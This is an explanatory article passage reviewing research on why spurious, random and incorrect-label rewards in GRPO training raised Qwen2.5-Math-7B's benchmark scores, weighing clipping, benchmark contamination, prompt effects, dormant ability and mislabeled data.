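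Results differed on AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models in the study. Ground truth was clearly ahead, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The score is an average over eight attempts at only 30 questions. Solving one more question in every attempt adds 3.3 points, so the best of the other rewards gained the equivalent of less than one and a half questions. Shao and colleagues think differences below about two points may be meaningless. They suspect that spurious rewards mostly bring out what a model learned in pretraining, which helps less on questions unlike anything it has seen.

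When responses were rewarded at random with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 fluctuated at first and eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. With a probability of 0, nothing changed, because all responses in a group received the same reward.

The run with a reward probability of 0.001 is the most surprising. A group of 16 responses contains a rewarded one with probability $1-0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%. Each step has 64 groups, so on average about one group per step contributed to the update. In that group, one randomly chosen response got an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 got −0.26 each.

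A coin-toss reward penalises good responses as often as it rewards them, and GRPO makes the advantages in each group sum to zero, so having mostly good responses does not by itself explain the gain. Gupta and Joshi give three competing explanations: an effect of clipping, contamination of the older benchmarks, and the strength of the starting model.

### Other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Four were versions of Meta's Llama 3, and two were versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3.

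The two Qwen2.5 models started at 41.6% and 3.0% on MATH-500 and improved clearly with every reward except the random one. One OLMo 2 model started at 9.0%, and OLMo2-7B-SFT, which had also learned to imitate example answers, started at 21.4%. Both gained substantially only from ground truth and stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained from rewards that carry information about correctness, including majority vote. For each weak or spurious reward, at least one model outside the Qwen family stayed flat or got worse.

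Three of the models had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Two of them, both Qwen2.5 Instruct models, barely improved with any reward, including ground truth. The third, a Llama model from the *Tulu 3* project, improved slightly on MATH-500 with ground truth. The most likely reason for these small improvements is that the earlier training had already produced the easy gains. A model that does not improve with a random reward may therefore have no room left to improve in this setup, and only a ground-truth run on the same model can show whether that is the reason.

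The team also tested two published methods that use very little supervision. Test-time reinforcement learning trains on the test questions without their answers and rewards agreement with the model's current majority answer. One-shot reinforcement learning trains on a single problem with a correct reference. One-shot training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, almost as much as training on the full set with ground truth. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not help the other models.

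These negative results are somewhat weaker than they look. Shao and colleagues did not tune the test-time method for each new model, because of the cost. For one-shot training they used the same problem for every model, although the method's inventors had noted that different models may need different problems. Shao and colleagues also left out one term of the original training objective. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% in their one-shot run, whereas the inventors' own version scored 71.2%. If the setup could lower a Qwen model's score by 16 points, it may also have hidden gains in other model families.

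Later work qualifies the OLMo 2 result as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used random rewards and newly generated arithmetic word problems to train versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its development. The version from the end of pretraining hardly changed when it trained on its own responses. It started at 2.5%, gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and reached 9.5% in its best run. The next version, saved shortly after the start of mid-training, which uses more curated and task-focused data, started at 13.5%, gained 13.7 points on average, and reached 57.0% in its best run.

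So random rewards can improve a model outside the Qwen family, sometimes by a lot. The best run was far above the average, though, so a single run is weak evidence. Because the problems were new, contamination can't fully explain these gains.

### Python programs that never run

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that distinguishes Qwen2.5-Math models from the others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a Python program partway through its solutions to 65.0% of MATH-500 problems. It can't run the program, so it writes the output it predicts and continues from there. The researchers call this code reasoning and detect it by searching the response for the word "python".

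One MATH-500 problem asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model applied the distance formula, wrote a program for the calculation, and gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then gave the exact answer, 3√13. On another problem, which asked for 999 in base six, the model wrote a conversion program and gave the output as 4323, but the right answer is 4343.

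Whether the model writes code depends on how a question is worded. It wrote the same kind of program and got the right answer when the researchers replaced 999 with 1000. But when they asked how to write the quantity 999 using only the digits 0 to 5, which is an equivalent problem, it reasoned in words without a program. They conjecture that the model saw many questions solved with code during pretraining and uses code on similar ones.

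Code reasoning is associated with higher accuracy in the Qwen2.5-Math models and lower accuracy in two other models. The table's figures are percentages on MATH-500 before training. For the last column, the researchers forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Score | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Score when forced to use Python |
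|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | 0 | – | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 18.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 0 | – | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | – | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | – | 36.8 | 8.2 |

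Shao and colleagues report Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on responses without code as both 28.0% and 35.0%. Only 28.0% is compatible with the overall score of 49.4%, and 35.0% is the share of responses without code. Some of the other figures are based on very few responses. For example, OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote only ten responses without code and got four of them right. Comparing accuracy with and without code can also mislead if models use code mainly on certain kinds of problems.

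Forcing Python is a better test because it changes the method but not the problems. One added sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points without any training, a slightly larger gain than it got from 300 steps of training with the format reward. The same sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 24.2 points, but it lowered the Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B by about 19 to 29 points.

### How training changed the use of code

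With most rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses that used code rose to around 90% within the first 15 steps. With the random reward it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. With ground truth it also rose quickly, then declined as the model became more accurate when reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues take this decline as a sign that ground truth taught the model something the other rewards did not.

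They then sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before and after training. For the format reward at step 150, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method before → after | Problems | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 314 | 191 | 212 |
| Words → code | 152 | 36 | 119 |
| Words → words | 23 | 13 | 21 |
| Code → words | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 357 |

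Of the 110 additional correct answers, 83 came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code. Averaged over the different rewards, such problems account for 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain and 78.7% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's. Qwen2.5-7B performs worse with code than without it, and 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it switched from code to words.

Switching to code can't be the only improvement, however. After training, the model solved 78% of the problems on which it had switched, but 68% of those on which it had used code all along. So the problems it first answered in words were probably not harder, and many of those first answers may have failed for other reasons. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5-Math models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, which answers with code often avoid. A reward of 1 for any response in which no string appears more than ten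 times also raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models, but it had little effect on the other models or lowered their scores.

### Rewarding and penalising Python

To test whether code reasoning causes the gains, Shao and colleagues rewarded it, giving a response 1 if it contained the word "python" and 0 otherwise. After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the added sentence, while the other models improved little.

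The reverse experiment added a condition to the existing rewards, so that a response earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B differ by reward:

- The format reward no longer improved the model.
- The incorrect-label reward gave the same gain on MATH-500 as before, and a smaller one on AMC and AIME.
- Ground truth still raised the scores.

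The format result is the strongest evidence that a spurious gain came from code reasoning, but the format reward may still have had some effect. The untrained model got 28.0% right when it answered in words, so a model that gives up code and still scores near 49% has become much better at answering in words. The added condition may have cancelled a gain from cleaner answers by taking away code, the model's best method.

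Rewarding only responses without Python code helped two other models. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse when trained with the plain format and incorrect-label rewards, but with Python excluded it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect-label reward. Qwen2.5-7B also often did better with the condition than without it. Both models almost always write code and do it badly, so a reward that discourages code moves them towards a better method even if it carries no information about the correct answers. Spurious rewards can therefore help models other than Qwen2.5-Math when they happen to discourage a method the model uses badly.

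### Why wrong labels might help

Shao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for how the incorrect-label reward works. Many of the wrong labels may be close to the right answer, so that rewarding a response that matches one mostly reinforces sound reasoning. Wrong labels may also work like a format reward, because a response can match a label only if it reaches a definite answer that the checker can extract. Their slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025) add that a few of the labels may have been variants of correct answers that the answer extractor failed to recognise.

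The Python experiment suggests that the second hypothesis is not a full explanation. If wrong labels worked only as a format reward, excluding Python should have removed their gain too, but on MATH-500 it didn't. The labels themselves seem to have helped, either because the near misses had sound reasoning behind them or because some labels the researchers thought were wrong were correct.

The result also conflicts with that of Yang and colleagues, whose model ended below its starting score with 90% active wrong labels. Shao and colleagues intended all their labels to be active. The two experiments used different models and numbers of problems. Shao and colleagues also set their wrong labels before training, so a model that improved could stop making the old mistakes.

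### The 2026 revision

Shao and colleagues posted the paper in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026, and it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. The 2025 abstract lists the gains from six kinds of training and leaves the exact mechanism to future work, although the paper already proposes clipping as the source of the random-reward gain. The revised abstract gives the same gains for random rewards and ground truth but omits figures for the other rewards. In it, Shao and colleagues propose clipping as the explanation because it amplifies behaviour that the model already favours, such as code reasoning. Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation.

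The interpretation has become more cautious too. The first abstract concludes that training must be bringing out useful reasoning learned in pretraining. The revised abstract still begins by claiming that spurious rewards can elicit strong mathematical reasoning, but ends by saying that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Both statements can be true only if the model could already reason this way and training merely made it do so more often. In the plain-language summary for the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, the team recommends that other researchers include runs with spurious rewards as controls.

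Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion, that training brings out existing abilities and does not teach new ones, to the amount of computing used in openly published work. Lambert argued in May 2025 that the leading companies were already spending far more on reinforcement learning, and that at such a scale models would learn new behaviour instead of only using old behaviour more often. The Qwen2.5-Math experiments are too small to test that claim.

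## Why rewards without correctness information raised scores

Format rewards and incorrect-label rewards depend on what a response contains, so it is not surprising that they change a model. Most of the dispute since June 2025 has therefore been about why random rewards, which do not depend on the response, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points.

### An average update of zero

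Suppose a fair coin sets the rewards for the eight responses in the marble group. If four earn the reward, they get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. Another round of tosses would distribute the signs differently, and over many rounds the advantage of any one response averages zero.

Shao and colleagues show that without clipping the average update is then zero too. A token's contribution to the update is its advantage $A$ times $\nabla_\theta w$, the change in the parameters that would raise its ratio $w$. Because the coin toss is independent of the response, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

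$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta w]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta w]=0$$

The model still changes, because each update makes some responses more likely and others less likely. These changes only partly cancel across rounds, so the parameters wander. In these experiments, each step collected 1,024 responses and used them 128 at a time, giving eight updates per step and 2,400 in a run of 300 steps. To explain the gain, we need either a steady push that the calculation leaves out or a reason why wandering raises the score more often than it lowers it.

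### The push that clipping adds

The calculation leaves out clipping. All eight updates in a step use the same responses and the same advantages. During the first update, the model is still the one that wrote the responses, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. By the later updates some ratios have moved. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, clipping then removes one of the two pushes for any token whose ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2:

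| Ratio of the token | Effect if the response was rewarded | Effect if it was not | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Push up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Push up | Push down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Push down | Down |

Let $\mu$ be the average size of the positive advantages times the chance of getting one. The negative advantages give the same number with a minus sign, because the two have to cancel. The average update for a token is then

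$$\mu\,\nabla_\theta w\ \text{ if } w<1-\varepsilon,\qquad 0\ \text{ if } 1-\varepsilon\le w\le 1+\varepsilon,\qquad -\mu\,\nabla_\theta w\ \text{ if } w>1+\varepsilon$$

With a fair coin and 16 responses per group, $\mu$ is about 0.48.

These pushes return a stray token to its range, but, as in the example from *DAPO*, the upper limit has no effect on a token that is already likely. In Shao and colleagues' example, a token that started at 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where the push is upward, but it can't pass its upper limit of 1.02 because a probability can't exceed 1. The same applies to any token that started above 0.833, so clipping can only push such tokens upward. An unlikely token can leave its range on either side after a tiny change. Over a long run, training should therefore shift probability towards whatever the model was already likely to write.

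The effect is probably weak in any single step. A token whose probability falls from 0.85 to 0.70 is still inside its range, so it is not pushed back, and the next step sets a new range around 0.70. The effect's size depends on how often tokens leave their range within eight updates.

If clipping strengthens a model's existing habits, its effect on scores depends on how well those habits work. Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards helped the Qwen2.5-Math models because their habit of writing Python worked well, whereas OLMo2-7B-SFT, which writes code badly, had no useful coding habit to strengthen.

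### Runs without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with clipping disabled in three ways. In one, they deleted the clip term from the code. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that each step made a single update, either by using all 1,024 responses at once or by collecting only 128. Every ratio is 1 during a single update, so clipping has no effect.

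With clipping, the model's average token probability, use of code and score all rose. Without clipping, token probabilities stayed about level, and in the main comparison none of the three variants reproduced the score gain within 650 steps.

Repeating the runs with different random seeds weakened this result. Without the clip term, scores varied widely, and some runs still reached high accuracy. The variants with changed batch sizes were steadier, but they made an eighth as many updates, so their flat scores may only reflect less training. Averaged over seeds, only the clipped runs improved. In 2025 Shao and colleagues still called the clipping explanation a conjecture and wrote that other factors might contribute.

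### How often clipping acts

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in December 2025 with the same learning rate, group size and clipping limit, and reached the opposite conclusion. Their unclipped runs often improved, and some of their clipped runs got worse. They also tried stricter limits, with six runs each at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Some of these runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% on MATH-500 whatever the limit.

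They also found that while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on random rewards, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They then split the training objective into an unclipped part and the correction made by the upper limit. For the settings in use, they calculated that the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction, and concluded that the effect of clipping is too small to be a learning signal.

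The measured share of tokens is good evidence that clipping rarely acts, but the factor of 17 proves less than it seems to. The larger part changes sign at random and mostly cancels over many updates, whereas a small push in a constant direction adds up. Random steps accumulate with the square root of their number, so a steady push one seventeenth as large would match their total after about 17² = 289 updates, and these runs made about 2,400. Nobody has shown that the whole correction points one way, so this is only a reason not to dismiss it. The calculation covers only the upper limit, while the upward push on a likely token comes from the lower one. It also assumes that no token has a probability below one in a million. If we allow one in ten million, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative.

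The two setups may have used different prompts. Chen and colleagues write that the original experiments left out the instruction to put the final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues list that instruction as their default. A difference would matter because the model's score depends heavily on the prompt.

### Clipping and entropy

Chen and colleagues do find that clipping changes the model. Entropy is high when many continuations are about equally likely and low when the model nearly always does the same thing. Under random rewards, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

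The rise in entropy without clipping fits their theory. With two options, random updates without clipping lower entropy on average when the more likely option has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it when the probability is above that. They sampled 500 DeepScaleR problems and found that the model's responses to 358 of them were lopsided enough for entropy to rise.

Both groups find that clipping lowers the model's entropy, but they disagree about whether this raised the score. According to Chen and colleagues, lower entropy helps only if the responses the model already favors are good. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping on past AIME problems, which are harder than those in DeepScaleR, its accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data and improved little. In an unclipped run on the same problems, accuracy and entropy both rose. This is fairly convincing evidence that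 entropy and accuracy can move independently. It is weaker evidence against the original explanation, since Shao and colleagues also say that reinforcing the model's habits helps only when those habits are good.

### Does a stronger model lose less?

Chen and colleagues offer their own explanation of who benefits. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are right. A perfect reward would give the right responses a total of $n(G-n)/G$ after GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Random rewards divert some of this to wrong responses, and Chen and colleagues call the loss "damage". Its average is

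$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 responses, the damage is 4 when eight are right, 3 when twelve are right and 1.75 when fourteen are right. The variance is a quarter of these figures. The damage is therefore smaller for a strong model, and its score should fluctuate less. This matches the training results, in which models that started near 70% improved smoothly and models that started near 50% oscillated.

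But the formula does not explain why a score should rise. Under random rewards, the right responses together receive zero on average, however many there are, so the damage always equals the total a perfect reward would have given them. That total is small for both strong and weak models. With 16 responses, the damage is 1.75 whether two or fourteen are right.

Their experiments are better evidence than the formula. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, improved on MATH-500 with random rewards and clipping by about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed after its gradients exploded around step 150. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, made steady early gains on past AIME problems. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less.

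These results show that random rewards can help models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Chen and colleagues use them as evidence that the gains are free of contamination, but that is less clear. Their paper notes that both the Llama model behind R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, though an appendix describes the Llama and QwQ families as uncontaminated. QwQ-32B comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which also made Qwen2.5-Math.

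### Algorithms that stay flat

In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues dispute that random rewards reliably help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, follow the true gradient of the expected reward or something close to it. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group, and it neither clips nor divides by the standard deviation. Both algorithms raised the score with correct rewards and left it unchanged with random ones.

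PPO and GRPO with random rewards changed the score considerably, but not always upwards. GRPO raised it under one random seed and lowered it under another.

The note also tests GRPO on a two-armed bandit, where a program repeatedly chooses between two options, which in this test had the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, favoured neither option, while GRPO drifted towards whichever one the program was more likely to choose at the start. So GRPO favours choices that are already likely, even when no language model is involved.

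Oertell and colleagues attribute the effect to heuristics such as clipping and normalising rewards. When the reward does not depend on the response, dividing by the standard deviation cannot by itself push training in a consistent direction, because the advantage still averages zero. Clipping is therefore the more likely source of the bias.

The note's language-model results are harder to compare with the others. Chen and colleagues point out that its experiments cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, used a different dataset, set the learning rate to a fifth of the original and halved the batch size. Still, the opposite results under two seeds resemble what they saw with clipping, where scores rose in some runs but not in others. A small, steady effect combined with much larger noise would produce this pattern, and a handful of runs could easily suggest either conclusion.

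### Problems the model had already seen

Consistently reinforcing a model's existing habits would raise its score only if those habits led to right answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the habits led to right answers on MATH-500 because the model had memorised the problems.

One test gives a model the first part of a problem and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. For example, a MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the words before "it true that", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and correctly answered 7, while Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question.

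The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given the same partial problems from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, which its makers refresh with new problems, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. Because the Qwen models often complete old problems but rarely new ones, their pretraining data almost certainly contained much of MATH-500.

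If the model remembered the answers, why did it score only 49.4% before training? Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, sharply lowers the scores of the untrained Qwen models. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 63.8% of MATH-500 correctly when given only the first 80% of each problem, compared with 49.4% on the complete problems in the original experiment.

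Shao and colleagues found that replacing the standard instruction with Latin placeholder text raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%. Training with random rewards for 300 steps raised it from the same baseline to 70.8%. Most of the gain from training therefore recovered accuracy that the model could already reach with a different prompt. This is consistent with memorisation, but equally consistent with any other ability that the standard prompt hid.

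### Arithmetic that nobody had written before

To remove contamination, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems at random. A program combined whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with between 1 and 20 steps. The answers usually have many decimal places, so an exact-match reward would almost never be 1. They used a graded reward instead. For an answer $a$ and a reference $b$ it is

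$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 50.1 to a problem whose answer is 50 earns 0.949.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, and tested it on 300 other problems of each kind. Correct rewards produced steady gains, and the trained model scored higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which they attribute to the model learning the format, and the gains faded on ten-step problems. When they inverted the reward so that wrong answers earned more than right ones, the model's performance collapsed.

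They conclude that contamination rather than strong mathematical ability explains the gains on MATH-500. Contamination is a plausible explanation for this model and benchmark, and Shao and colleagues had also found that the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. But random arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. It requires long exact calculations, and the model may have no better method that it already knows but seldom uses. A model with strong but hidden ability in contest mathematics could therefore also fail to improve on random arithmetic.

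Wu and colleagues also compared responses from before and after training, using a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. On MATH-500 the overlap was 0.601 after random rewards and 0.555 after correct ones. On the ten-step problems it was 0.251 after random rewards and 0.193 after correct ones. They took the high overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised text. But the gap between the benchmarks is about as large under correct rewards, so it probably reflects the kind of problem more than the kind of reward.

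They treat clipping and memorisation as parts of the same explanation. If a model has memorised a solution, its tokens have high probabilities, and clipping can only push such tokens up. A typical token in the ten-step problems has a probability near 0.5 and a clipping range of 0.4 to 0.6, so it mostly stays where the upward and downward pushes cancel. On this view, clipping pushes the model toward tokens it already finds likely, and this helps because those tokens belong to memorised solutions.

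### Looking inside the trained model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation in the internal computations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. They used Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B for comparison.

Yan and colleagues first measure perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with incorrect labels, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of problem and answer. On LiveMathBench, perplexity stayed high. In the Llama and OLMo models, spurious training raised perplexity on both the answers and the full text. Yan and colleagues interpret the split in Qwen as a sign of a shortcut that leads from a problem straight to a stored answer.

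They then copied internal values from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this reproduced. In Qwen, accuracy stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Copying the feed-forward parts of a layer, which are thought to store facts, reproduced more of the accuracy than copying the attention parts, which move information between tokens. They found no comparable pattern in Llama. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report that strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers raises or lowers performance on contaminated benchmarks.

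These experiments show where the model changed more clearly than what changed. For the internal tests, Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions it got right because it switched to Python. Their partial-prompt tests support memorisation on MATH-500, but the internal tests alone cannot distinguish recalling an answer from choosing a better method.

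Their results also suggest that memorisation doesn't explain all of the gain. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly with spurious rewards, and accuracy improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

### Two models trained on the same responses

Mao and colleagues (2026) make that last possibility their main explanation. They call an ability dormant if the model has it but does not yet use it reliably, and they argue that random rewards can bring it out, even on their newly generated word problems.

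Their most useful experiment separates the model that writes the responses from the model that learns from them. The same two versions of OLMo-2-7B, from the end of pretraining and from early mid-training, each wrote a fixed set of responses, and both then trained on each set with the same random rewards. There were 16 runs of 500 updates for every combination. The figures are accuracy in per cent and gains in percentage points:

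| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training version gained more on average from each set. Since both versions saw the same responses with the same rewards, this counts against the idea that a gain depends on how many good responses the random rewards happen to fall on. Chen and colleagues' formula therefore cannot explain why one version gained more than the other, though response quality may explain why the second set worked better than the first. The result is compatible with clipping, because clipping acts on each version's probabilities.

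In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. One set of prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and mark the answer, while the other contained only random tokens. A later mid-training version of OLMo-2-7B scored 20.5% on real problems before this training. Training on prompts with the instruction raised its accuracy to as much as 68.5%, but without the instruction its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout training. No prompt contained a solvable problem, so training cannot have reinforced correct solutions. It may have reinforced a general way of answering that the instruction brought out. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

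They acknowledge that the mechanism might be superficial, for example a more reliable way of choosing the next token.

### Why the best run is a poor guide

When the mid-training version trained on the other version's responses with random rewards, it gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs. The best run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, accounted for more than nine tenths of the total gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each on average, so the best run alone greatly overstates the typical effect.

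The best of many runs can show a large gain even when training has no tendency to raise scores. If each run's score drifted at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 16 runs would end about 18 points above the start on average, and the best of 32 about 21 points above. In either case, a developer should expect no gain from another run.

Picking the best run also uses the answer key. The reward contains no information about correctness, but finding the best of the 16 final models requires scoring all of them against the key. Mao and colleagues exclude this kind of selection from the formal definition of their method, which uses the mean, but several of their charts and headline figures show the best run.

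The mean can also mislead because accuracy cannot fall below zero. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so random drift could still produce a positive average change. This is less of a concern for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started near 50%.

In another experiment, each version of OLMo-2-7B trained on its own fresh responses. The version from shortly after the start of mid-training gained 26.8 points on average over eight runs. Nearly all of that gain came from four runs that ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four finished on average close to where they began. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

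Correct rewards began to help at an earlier stage of pretraining than random rewards did. The model from the end of pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones, while a model from much earlier in pretraining gained less than one point from either. So the knowledge a model needs to benefit from correct rewards seems to develop first, and the ability to benefit from random rewards later and less dependably.

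### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap because they answer different questions. Clipping concerns the direction in which random rewards push a model, while contamination and dormant ability concern what the model finds when it moves that way. Each one still makes a prediction that the others do not:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Over many runs with equal numbers of updates, the average gain disappears when clipping is off | Shao and colleagues found this on average; Chen and colleagues saw unclipped runs improve often |
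| Strength of the model | Gains follow the share of right responses in the groups | Stronger models gained more, but two versions of OLMo 2 gained differently from identical responses |
| Contamination | Gains appear only on problems that the model saw in pretraining | Fits Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random arithmetic; does not fit OLMo 2 on new word problems |
| Dormant ability | Gains appear on new problems, and even after training on meaningless questions if the prompt names the task | Only Mao and colleagues have tested this, with large differences between runs |

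For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, contamination and the hidden effect of the prompt are the best-supported reasons why scores had so much room to rise. Clipping is a plausible reason why training raised them, but the evidence is mixed. A more decisive experiment would train the same model with and without clipping, test it on old and new problems, and report the mean over many seeds. Each experiment described here varies only some of these conditions.

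## Training on answers confirmed to be wrong

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.1 points on MATH-500 after training on labels classed as incorrect. One possible explanation, which does not apply to random rewards, is that some of these labels were correct. Each label was the model's most common answer to a problem, and Shao and colleagues classed it as incorrect if it did not match the stored answer. But a mismatch can also mean that the stored answer is incomplete or that the checker did not recognise an equivalent expression. In March 2026, Zhu and Kang reported that 8 of 20 randomly chosen labels were correct.

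### Re-checking the labels

They then re-checked the whole set by giving OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro each problem with its stored answer and having it list every valid answer. Math-Verify checked whether each supposedly incorrect label matched an answer on that list. GPT-5 then judged the labels that didn't match, with instructions to ignore differences in form. In one example from those instructions, the problem asks whether any fraction equal to 7/13 has a denominator 24 larger than its numerator. The stored answer is 28/52, but the judge should also accept "Yes".

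Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, added the errors they found to its instructions, and repeated the check on a new sample. The last sample of 100 contained no errors, so the judge's error rate is probably below 3%.

The process removed 16.4% of the labels, or about 2,500, and left 12,769. Incomplete stored answers account for 9.0 of the 16.4 points, and missed equivalences account for the rest. If GPT-5 Pro mistakenly lists a wrong answer as valid, the only effect is the loss of a usable wrong label. Omitting a valid answer does more harm, because a correct label may then stay in the set.

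In the first sample of 20, 40% of the labels were correct. If the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of that size would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. Either the sample was unlucky or the process missed some correct labels, and the clean final inspection makes bad luck more likely.

### Scores after training on the cleaned set

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for three passes through the data, or 600 steps. The model trained on the cleaned wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. The AIME and AMC figures each cover two editions, one older than the model and one newer, and the 10-point gap on AIME equals six questions. A separate series in the same paper gives gaps of 8.6, 11.4 and 8.9 points, so the figures are probably accurate to within a point or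 two.

Training on wrong labels did no better than training with the format reward. The two models scored about the same on some tests, and on others the model trained on wrong labels scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower.

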